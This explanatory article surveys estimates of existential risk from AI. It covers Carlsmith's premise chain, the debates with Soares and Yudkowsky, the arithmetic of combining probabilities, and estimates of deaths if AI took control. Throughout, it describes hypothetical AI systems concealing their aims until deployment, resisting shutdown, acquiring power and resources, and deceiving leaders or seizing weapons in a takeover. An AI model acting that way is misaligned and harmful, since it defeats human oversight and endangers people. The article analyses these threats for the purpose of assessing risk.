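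The claim about aims comes from how developers make modern AI. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims in directly, and the model ends up with whatever aims happened to produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown not crafted", in the wording of a critical summary by Mind Matters (2025). They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. A system might also behave well for the wrong reason. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could hide its aims until developers had released it.

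The next step in the argument is known as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would benefit from many of the same things. A system that tries to cut a shipping company's costs and one that tries to prove theorems would both get further with more computers, and both would fail if their operators switched them off. Either could therefore have a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even without hating anyone. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the people doing so.

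Such a system could break into computers, steal or earn money, pay or persuade people to act for it, and run many copies of itself. But Carlsmith also notes that science and manufacturing need buildings and equipment that are hard to hide, that a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, and that humans would have AI systems of their own. He therefore treats the move from seeking power to getting it as a separate premise. His argument ends with humans disempowered, whether or not they die.

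### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares think that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. Someone could accept this claim and still have a low p(doom) because she expects governments to ban the technology in time. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999 per cent, but the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, denies this and calls such certainty "insane".

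Soares explained much of his confidence in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which include Carlsmith's replies. He thinks that a system's ability to gain overwhelming power depends mainly on how well it thinks, and much less on factories and armies. Living cells already contain machinery that builds complicated molecules from instructions. A system that understood proteins well enough, he argues, could design its own molecular machines, pay for the parts anonymously and hire people online to do the physical work.

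Soares also expects abilities to arrive in jumps, because a system that gets 90 per cent of the way to a working design does not get 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith was unconvinced, and replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve. Gradual progress would probably bring accidents that do great harm but that people can contain and learn from. Soares thinks that only a narrow range of ability lies between a harmless system and an unstoppable one, so the world may never get such a warning. He also doubts that people would respond well to one.

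Much of the pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes from the prospect of having no second chance. As Adler points out in a review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. With enough attempts people might well solve it, as they have solved other engineering problems, but a failed attempt with a superintelligence could be the last. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how sudden the change will be. Carlsmith's argument depends on this less, because it allows for many systems that gain power over years.

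### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six of his premises come true by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it in the table are true, so he could multiply them. The last column shows the running product for someone who gave every premise 95 per cent.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | His running total | Running total with 95% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
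| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 95% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 86% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 81% |
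| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 77% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 74% |

Both totals come from the same structure:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

No step differs greatly between the two calculations, but together the differences make the second result more than fourteen times the first. Two people can therefore agree on what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur and still disagree about whether it is unlikely or probable.

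Soares's estimates are close to those of the imaginary person in the last column. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent, again for a total of about 5 per cent. Soares gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent, and said that even this seemed a bit low. His estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their disagreement about whether anyone will build the systems by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3 (0.85 ÷ 0.65), and their disagreement about the difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 2.7. The largest factor, 4.75, comes from their disagreement about whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity once deployed. Faster progress in AI would therefore do little to resolve their overall disagreement.

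In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one premise besides the arrival of the technology, because his original figures for the other five multiply to only 7.9 per cent even if that arrival is certain. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. Low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

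Twelve people who reviewed his work gave estimates from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent. The group was small and chosen for its interest in the subject, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general think. But the spread shows that people can use the same structure and still reach very different estimates.

### Shapira's eleven claims

Liron Shapira, who hosts the Doom Debates podcast, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at roughly 50 per cent. He lists eleven claims and contends that anyone who rejects the argument for doom must accept at least one of them. In response, the blogger Liam Robins gave probabilities for most of the claims. The table shows Robins's first published figures, from June 2025, and the step of the argument that each claim would block.

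| Claim | Robins's probability | Step it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is not coming soon (by 2040, in his reading) | 15% | 1 |
| AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1 |
| AI will not be a physical threat | 1% | 4 |
| Greater intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 2 |
| Developers can catch and stop a misaligned system | 20% | 4 |
| Abilities will grow at a manageable pace | Counted with the claim above | 4 |
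| AI will not try to expand without limit | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| People can solve the alignment of superintelligence | 20% | 2 |
| Peace will follow once they have solved it | 80% | None; it concerns what comes after alignment |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 5 |
| Predicting doom is bad reasoning | No figure | The method itself |

After some revisions Robins got 37.5 per cent from these steps, which he thought far too high. He then multiplied it by three discounts: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were much less worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. This brought him down to 3.38 per cent. In 2026 he repeated the exercise and got 42.22 per cent from the steps. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with a weighted average, in which the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88 per cent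 counted for 60 per cent:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

His p(doom) had risen fivefold in about a year, mostly because he changed the last stage of the calculation. Applying the new average to his old 37.5 per cent would have given 15.5 per cent. He admits that the 60 per cent weight was largely arbitrary, and so was the kind of average. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives about 5 per cent from the same two estimates. In 2025 he had also mistakenly called his discounts Bayes factors. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability, so the correct result was about 5 per cent.

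The superforecasters' 0.88 per cent also refers to a different event, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so Robins's final figure mixes two meanings of doom. He is not unusually careless. Unlike most people who state a p(doom), he published his working, so readers can check it. The title of Shapira's interview with him, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, shows that he is willing to change his mind.

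### How multiplication can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be very hard to control or fairly manageable. They give each of six premises a 90 per cent chance of being true if AI is hard to control, and a 40 per cent chance if it is manageable. Each premise considered alone then has a 65 per cent chance, and multiplying six of these gives 7.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.4⁶, which is 27 per cent. It is higher because each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that AI is hard to control, so if the first five are true, the sixth has an 89 per cent chance.

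Daniel Kokotajlo may have made a correction of this sort in his review of Carlsmith's argument. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. One of his objections was that long chains of premises tend to push estimates down.

The number of steps can also affect the answer. Someone who says 50 per cent whenever she is unsure will get 12.5 per cent from three premises and 1.6 per cent from six. As a check, Soares suggests listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If the same person lists three and gives each 50 per cent, the chance of survival is 12.5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5 per cent, even though she is just as unsure as before. Carlsmith replied that the conditions on Soares's list were not all necessary, since humanity might survive even if AI arrived soon or alignment researchers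 were not very competent. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires.

Any single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith treats his result as a lower limit for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. The chain leaves out more of the risk from AI catastrophes of every kind. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe at about 12 per cent, with half of that coming from scenarios in which humans do not lose control of AI, such as those where AI makes other dangers worse.

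Treating every premise as nearly certain can push an estimate too high. Six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, while six at 99 per cent multiply to 94 per cent. Few people can tell by reflection whether a claim about a technology that does not yet exist deserves 90 or 99 per cent, yet that choice moves the estimate from about even odds to near certainty. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* also urges caution about high probabilities because people who expect catastrophe offer very different arguments for it, though it does not count this as evidence against the risk.

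Very small probabilities affect the total just as much. The philosopher David Thorstad, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, arrived at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. His total is this low mainly because he gave 0.1 per cent to the premise about the difficulty of alignment and 0.5 per cent to the growth of power-seeking into permanent disempowerment. Raising both to 10 per cent, which would still be sceptical, would make his total 2,000 times larger.

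### The objection to counting possible aims

The argument that training produces unwanted aims often relies on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and nothing favours the Ys, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that a huge number of possible aims are compatible with good behaviour during training and only a few of them are safe, so a trained system will probably have an unsafe one.

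Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly target arguments that future systems will scheme, or pretend to share our aims while planning to take power. They argue that training does not pick an aim at random, so the number of possible aims is no evidence of which one it will produce. They add that the same reasoning would predict that trained neural networks usually fail on new examples, because far more possible networks memorise their training examples than learn the underlying pattern. In practice, trained networks usually work on new examples.

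Defenders of the argument reply that engineers spent years learning how to prevent memorisation, and could do so because each failure was visible and did little harm. Nobody yet has a proven method to prevent scheming, and a system that schemes well would conceal the failure. This is a fair point about how hard the problem might be, but it relies on facts about training and testing, and no longer on the number of possible aims.

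Belrose and Pope's criticism removes one reason to expect unwanted aims, but it does not show that training produces the intended ones. Alex Turner also rejected counting arguments, in a memo on his website, TurnTrout, and wrote that the field was partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". Yet he gave a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, so he evidently has other reasons for concern.

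The comparison with evolution has similar limits. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory. Carlsmith argues more narrowly, in his exchange with Soares, that evolution had no foresight, so its failure to give humans the "right" aim is weak evidence about developers who watch for unwanted aims and change the training when they find them. The analogy shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants another, but not how often this will happen when someone is trying to prevent it.

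### The objection that power-seeking and self-improvement lack support

Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence. Even if power would help a system achieve its aims, the system won't necessarily try to get it. It might have goals that extend only to its current task, be confined to a narrow field, or have learned in training that attempts to gain power end badly. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, pointed out that humans are not especially power-seeking, although power would help most of them get what they want.

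Defenders can reply that most people don't try to seize power partly because they would fail and because they need the goodwill of others, and that neither reason might hold back a system far more capable than its overseers. Carlsmith's premises also don't require every system to seek power, since a few of the many in use could be enough. But this reply applies only to systems with long-term aims that extend beyond their assigned tasks. Whether training creates such aims is an empirical question that the general argument about the usefulness of power can't settle.

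Thorstad has separately criticised the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. The pace depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays under two years however many doublings there are. If each takes 50 per cent longer than the last, the fifth alone takes about five years. Better AI speeds up research, but research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the same rate. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could slow progress further.

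This criticism weakens the strong form of the argument more than it weakens Carlsmith's. Slower improvement would give people time to notice and correct failures, which makes it less likely that they will get only one attempt. Carlsmith puts little emphasis on self-improvement, and even Soares says his own view does not strongly rely on AI speeding up its own development before it becomes dangerous. Slow improvement could still end in loss of control if each generation of systems hid its failures, or if companies kept using systems they knew to be unsafe.

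### The objection that institutions and physical limits slow AI down

Some critics question the step from a very capable system to one that nobody can stop. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published by Understanding AI, calls it the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case and argues that they overrate how much AI will transform the world and underrate how easily humans can stay in control. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, lists it among three questions that their book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

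Narayanan and Kapoor develop this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and the still slower work of changing how organisations operate. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Hospitals, banks and armies have similar reasons to move slowly with AI, along with laws that require them to. An organisation would want to see a system work reliably on less important tasks before giving it control over anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep power in human hands even if alignment remains imperfect.

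One reply is that a hostile system could act without permission. If it can break into computers and hire people online, slow purchasing by hospitals will not stop it. Good performance on small tasks may also be misleading, because a system with long-term aims would have reason to behave well until it could succeed at something larger. Carlsmith adds that competition rewards the least cautious organisations and pressures others to follow. Institutional delay is therefore better evidence against a sudden takeover than against a gradual loss of control. It gives governments and companies more time to act, but they might not use it.

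The final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is also open to doubt. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument and put the overall risk at only 0.5 per cent, expected powerful AI to take longer and thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily. He also gave the final premise a probability of 50 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 95, because he thought the aims of uncorrected systems would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human ones. Both figures for this premise reflect judgements about how good a future under AI control would be, not estimates of how many people would die before it came about.

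## How many people would die if AI systems took control

Most p(doom) figures, including Carlsmith's, give only the probability of losing control to AI systems. Forecasting deaths also requires an estimate of the share of humanity that would die if that happened.

Some researchers don't estimate how many people a takeover would kill because they think the answer makes little practical difference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that people should probably act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of humanity on average, since humans would lose control of the future in either case. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed, writing that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Anyone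 who tells the public that a takeover means certain death therefore needs good grounds for that specific claim.

### Christiano's separate estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated the chance of an AI takeover separately from the chance that most humans die. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent: 15 per cent by systems that humans build and 7 per cent by smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave a 46 per cent chance that the future is irreversibly damaged within the same ten years.

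These estimates overlap, and the table splits them into outcomes that don't.

| Outcome | Probability | Do most people die? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most humans | 11% | Yes |
| AI takeover that most humans survive | 11% | No |
| Mass death without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | Yes |
| Other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% | No |
| No irreversible damage | 54% | No |

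Christiano's estimates imply that most people would survive in half of the cases where AI takes over. He put the chance that most people die at 20 per cent, and nearly half of that comes from outcomes without a takeover. By "most" he meant more than 50 per cent, so his chance of at least three quarters of humanity dying can be no higher than 20 per cent. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity's future is ruined, but 26 of those 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI is built.

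Forecasters differ widely in how much of their p(doom) comes from people dying. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent on the Doom Debates podcast and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's p(doom) is almost four times as high on the broadest definition, but mass death makes up less than half of it.

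Christiano said that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next. Only the 15 per cent had much to do with his job. His spoken estimates were even less precise. Fortune (2023) quoted him from the podcast Bankless as giving "maybe" a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover with "many, most humans dead", and a chance of doom that might reach 50-50 soon after AI matches humans. The 10 per cent is close to his written figure of 11, and the 50-50 is close to his written 46. A listener who remembered only "50-50" could easily have mistaken it for the chance of dying.

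### The arithmetic of the conversion

If T stands for an AI takeover, and the vertical bar means "given that", the chance of losing at least three quarters of humanity is

P(D ≥ 0.75) = P(T) × P(D ≥ 0.75 | T) + P(no T) × P(D ≥ 0.75 | no T)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a takeover a 30 per cent chance and thinks that half of all takeovers would kill at least three quarters of humanity. Takeovers then contribute 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 per cent, to her forecast. She must also add equally deadly disasters in which AI never takes control, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. If she gives these a 5 per cent chance in a world without a takeover, they add 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 percentage points, for a total of 18.5 per cent.

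An estimate of the chance that AI will kill most of humanity can depend as much on how deadly a takeover would be as on how likely one is. If the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent, the chance of one that kills most of humanity is 3 per cent for someone who thinks a tenth of takeovers would be that deadly, and 27 per cent for someone who thinks nine tenths would.

A published p(doom) often can't be used as P(T), the chance of a takeover, because it may include other kinds of disaster. Christiano puts the chance of mass death from a takeover at 11 per cent. Someone who mistook his broader figure of 46 per cent for his chance of a takeover, and halved it to allow for takeovers that most people survive, would get 23 per cent.

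### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be around 25 per cent. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort". His definition of death includes changing someone's mind without consent until they are effectively a different person, and he counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years.

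AI systems might kill people to take or keep power. This danger is greater with weaker systems, because a system with only a slight advantage over people may have no other reliable way to stop them from launching missiles or building a rival. A system with an overwhelming advantage can ignore resistance. Greenblatt thinks that, if industrial expansion had not already killed everyone, AI systems would kill about 25 per cent of people on average for these reasons, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

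He keeps this estimate fairly low partly because human coups tend to kill few people. Violence provokes resistance, so a system that gains influence slowly may do better by avoiding violence. Several commenters found the comparison unconvincing because a coup leader usually wants a population to govern, and even one who only wants a country's minerals needs foreign buyers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI system with its own robots and factories wouldn't need people to govern or trade with. It would therefore have one less reason to avoid killing people, but the objection doesn't show that killing them would help it.

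People could also die as a side effect of AI systems' industrial growth. Systems that built factories and power plants as fast as physics allowed might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials. Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that this kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. That leaves a 10 per cent chance that a high fraction die but some people survive. This adds about 7 percentage points to his expected death toll, which implies that about 70 per cent of people die in those cases on average.

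The remaining possibility is that AI systems want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death. Humans feature prominently in AI training data, so a system could end up with strange preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because a system that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8 per cent and of extinction at 4 per cent.

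He combines the three into a 25 per cent chance of extinction and an average toll of about 35 per cent in the other cases:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt later raised his estimates for industrial expansion in the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance that it kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance that it causes something close to extinction at 25 per cent. If his other estimates stay the same and the three causes are independent, the overall chance of extinction after a takeover rises to about 32 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.95).

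### The case that AI would spare people

The main argument that some people would survive is that a superintelligence could keep humans alive using almost none of its resources. Greenblatt and Christiano both think the largest drawback for the system would be delay. It would have to move people into shelters before the heat from its factories made the Earth unliveable, or else build more of its industry in space. Because the universe is expanding, a few galaxies would move out of reach during the wait. Greenblatt expects the shelters to take less than a month, and almost certainly less than a year, and to reduce the resources the system could eventually use by less than a billionth.

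Christiano, replying to Soares, estimated that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI systems' resources. A trillionth of humanity's annual budget is about 100 dollars, and people already spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring gods they don't believe in. Even a very slight concern for humans could be enough to keep AI systems from killing them as a side effect of construction.

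Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have such a motive. He first put the chance that the motive fails to save people at 20 per cent, then lowered it to 15 because some systems might care much more than the minimum. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72 per cent chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to 75 per cent because some systems may not want to expand quickly, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of mass death from this cause.

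A slight motive to keep humans alive could fail for several reasons. An impatient system might care far more about avoiding a month's delay than a patient one would. A system might also neglect something so unimportant to it, much as large organisations neglect tiny goals unrelated to their main work. Several AI systems might be competing with one another. A few days' delay, which would hardly matter to a system without rivals, can decide a war, so a system that stopped to build shelters for people could lose. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

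AI systems might want to spare humans because they were trained on human writing, which contains plenty of concern for the weak. They might also spare humans as a form of trade. Greenblatt suggests that aliens they meet later might reward them for it, or that they could engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He attributed about 60 per cent of his optimism about AI motives to trade and 40 per cent to care, though he was unsure.

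That answer weakens the case considerably, because nobody has observed any of these trading partners and the theory of such bargains is contested. Greenblatt later gave a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would care enough to spare humans without any trade. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided they care about such trade and nobody offers more for something else. If the two were independent and the conditions always held, the chance that AI systems had at least one of these motives would be 84 per cent (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), close to his original figure. But he accepts that the two are correlated, so on his assumptions the chance must be lower.

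### The replies from Soares and Yudkowsky

In his essay, Soares argues that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and even if it left the Earth alone, people would freeze once it enclosed the Sun to collect its power. It would also have a reason to act early, because humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another. Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that cows are still useful. The number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and many of those that remain are alive because people like them.

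Christiano accepted that an AI could gain a little by killing people, but thought the essay had avoided the central question of whether AI systems would care about humans even a tiny amount. He thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. Soares replied that he had written only about a system that doesn't care at all. He also said he wasn't claiming high confidence that humanity would miss out on a small future somewhere, perhaps in an alien zoo.

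He and Yudkowsky think a little concern is nearly as hard to produce as a lot. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session with Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that a system "would only need to care for us by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity. He compared the task to making an old operating system behave like Windows 11 for a small part of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. The comparison works if concern has to be built on purpose. Christiano argues that training is messy and might produce some concern by accident, which can't happen with Windows 11.

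Even if an AI system came to care about humans by accident, that might not help them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a system's preferences would distort one another, just as people who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites. A system that liked humans could edit them to suit its taste, grant wishes so carelessly that someone could wish everyone dead, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. These are good reasons to expect a bad future but weaker reasons to expect a high death toll, because billions of people could go on living in several of these examples.

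Forecasters disagree partly about what counts as death, so two of them could imagine the same event and report death tolls of zero and 100 per cent. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI system would care about something resembling humans, but he would not count anyone as spared if it replaced humanity with an improved copy. Greenblatt counts people whose brains are scanned into computers against their will as dead only if they would still object after reflection.

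A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI system might like having humans around and still prefer an extra galaxy, because one galaxy is a huge gain even if it's a billionth of the total. Similarly, someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of resources, however much that share could buy. Humans often behave like this, and few would kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. The main crux of the dispute is probably whether a trained AI system would have preferences of this kind, and neither side had an experiment to support its view.

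### Losing control without a massacre

Control could also pass to AI systems without anyone seizing it, a process that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 as gradual disempowerment. Suppose companies and governments hand work to AI because it is cheaper and better, and each decision looks sensible at the time. After some decades, people might no longer provide the labour, taxes or soldiers on which governments once depended. They may then be unable to reverse those decisions.

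The share of people who die in such a future could be zero. It could also be high if people lost their incomes and nobody with power had a reason to feed them, but those deaths might happen too slowly for a question about a five-year period to count them. Greenblatt's 50 per cent doesn't apply to much of this process, because he excludes power that AI systems gain by making deals with humans and mostly honouring them. Multiplying a broad estimate for disempowerment by his figure would therefore give more deaths than his reasoning supports.

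*Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked separately about mass death and disempowerment without mass death. The median estimate for each was 15 per cent if people build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered a question on definitions did not count disempowerment as doom. Only 12 people gave a figure for mass death and no more than seven for disempowerment, so the medians are weak evidence of what other people think.

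### Whether the toll would be close to zero or close to everyone

Some critics of Greenblatt's estimates think that intermediate death tolls are improbable. One of them, the writer John Clark Levin, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between.

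Levin argues that people who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight, and would either win early or convince the AI system that it had to exterminate them. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half of the passengers. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum survey said that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead".

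The airliner is a poor model of humanity because its passengers all crash together. A disaster that kills everyone in one country may kill half the population in another, so worldwide many people would die and many would survive. Levin's argument about resistance is better, but it assumes that people keep fighting. Defeated populations have usually surrendered, and a system strong enough to disarm them might gain nothing from killing the survivors.

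Levin also says that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of humanity on average. That number is what one gets by treating all 37 per cent of his deadly outcomes as takeovers, assuming an average toll of half in the middle group, and leaving out takeovers that kill almost nobody:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If another 10 of his 63 points were bloodless takeovers, the average would drop to about 70 per cent. His figure therefore seems to leave out such takeovers, which Christiano and Greenblatt consider common.

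A commenter under Soares's essay, whom others call Ryan and who is probably Greenblatt, gave a much higher probability to outcomes between almost everyone surviving and almost everyone dying. He first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then lowered it to about 20 per cent. He put the chance that it kills more than half at 40 per cent. On his revised figures, half of the takeovers that kill a majority would leave at least 1 per cent of humanity, or 83 million people, alive.

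The next table shows the chance, under each set of estimates, that a takeover would kill at least three quarters of people, and multiplies it by the invented 30 per cent chance of a takeover. The upper limit for Greenblatt's notes comes from his expected toll of 50 per cent. Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of that toll, and the other 25 allow at most a 33 per cent chance (0.25 ÷ 0.75) of a partial toll of three quarters or more.

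| Estimate | Chance that a takeover kills at least 75% | With a 30% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | At most 50% | At most 15% |
| The commenter called Ryan | 20–40% | 6–12% |
| Greenblatt's notes, before he revised them | 25–58% | 8–17% |
| Levin, if takeovers always kill more than 1% | 78–100% | 24–30% |

The ranges come from a few people who know one another's arguments and had no data on takeovers. Still, the ranges make it hard to defend a conditional probability near zero, or to treat near-certain death as the common view among those who take the danger seriously.

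A death toll of about three quarters of humanity requires the killing to stop while 2.1 billion people are still alive. An AI system bent on extermination would have little reason to stop there, since the survivors would know what it was and might try to destroy it. Wars and famines can easily leave many survivors, because wars end when one side gives up and famines spare some regions. A failed takeover could also leave many survivors. For example, an AI system might release a pandemic and then lose, leaving humans in charge of a ruined world, and those deaths would count under "no T" in the formula. Forecasters who mainly fear extermination should therefore give a 75 per cent loss almost the same probability as extinction, while those who mainly fear war, famine or a failed takeover should give it a much higher probability than extinction.

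## Studies of what could physically kill billions of people

Estimates of how deadly an AI takeover would be depend mostly on guesses about what AI systems would want. Researchers don't need such guesses to study what could physically kill billions of people. They can use historical records of epidemics and famines, and climate models can help estimate how much food would grow under a darkened sky. This work suggests that killing every human would be extremely hard, but that killing most of them might be possible with the nuclear weapons countries already have.

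### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether humans are too numerous and too scattered for AI to wipe out. In their report, which RAND published in May 2025, they asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would have refuted it. They looked for one in nuclear war, pandemics and the deliberate heating of the climate.

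Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". Even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not have disproved his hypothesis. The study's conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard is therefore little help in estimating the chance that three quarters of humanity would die. Its findings on each route to extinction are more useful for that.

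The team rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction. Long extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describe three ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI system could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical signals, or it could gain control of weapons without permission. But Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

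Pandemics worried the team more. Vermeer writes that engineered pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality and that AI could help to spread them around the world. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would shut themselves off, so the AI system would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means. Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat in his article, but in the report the team concluded only that it couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not "rule out the possibility".

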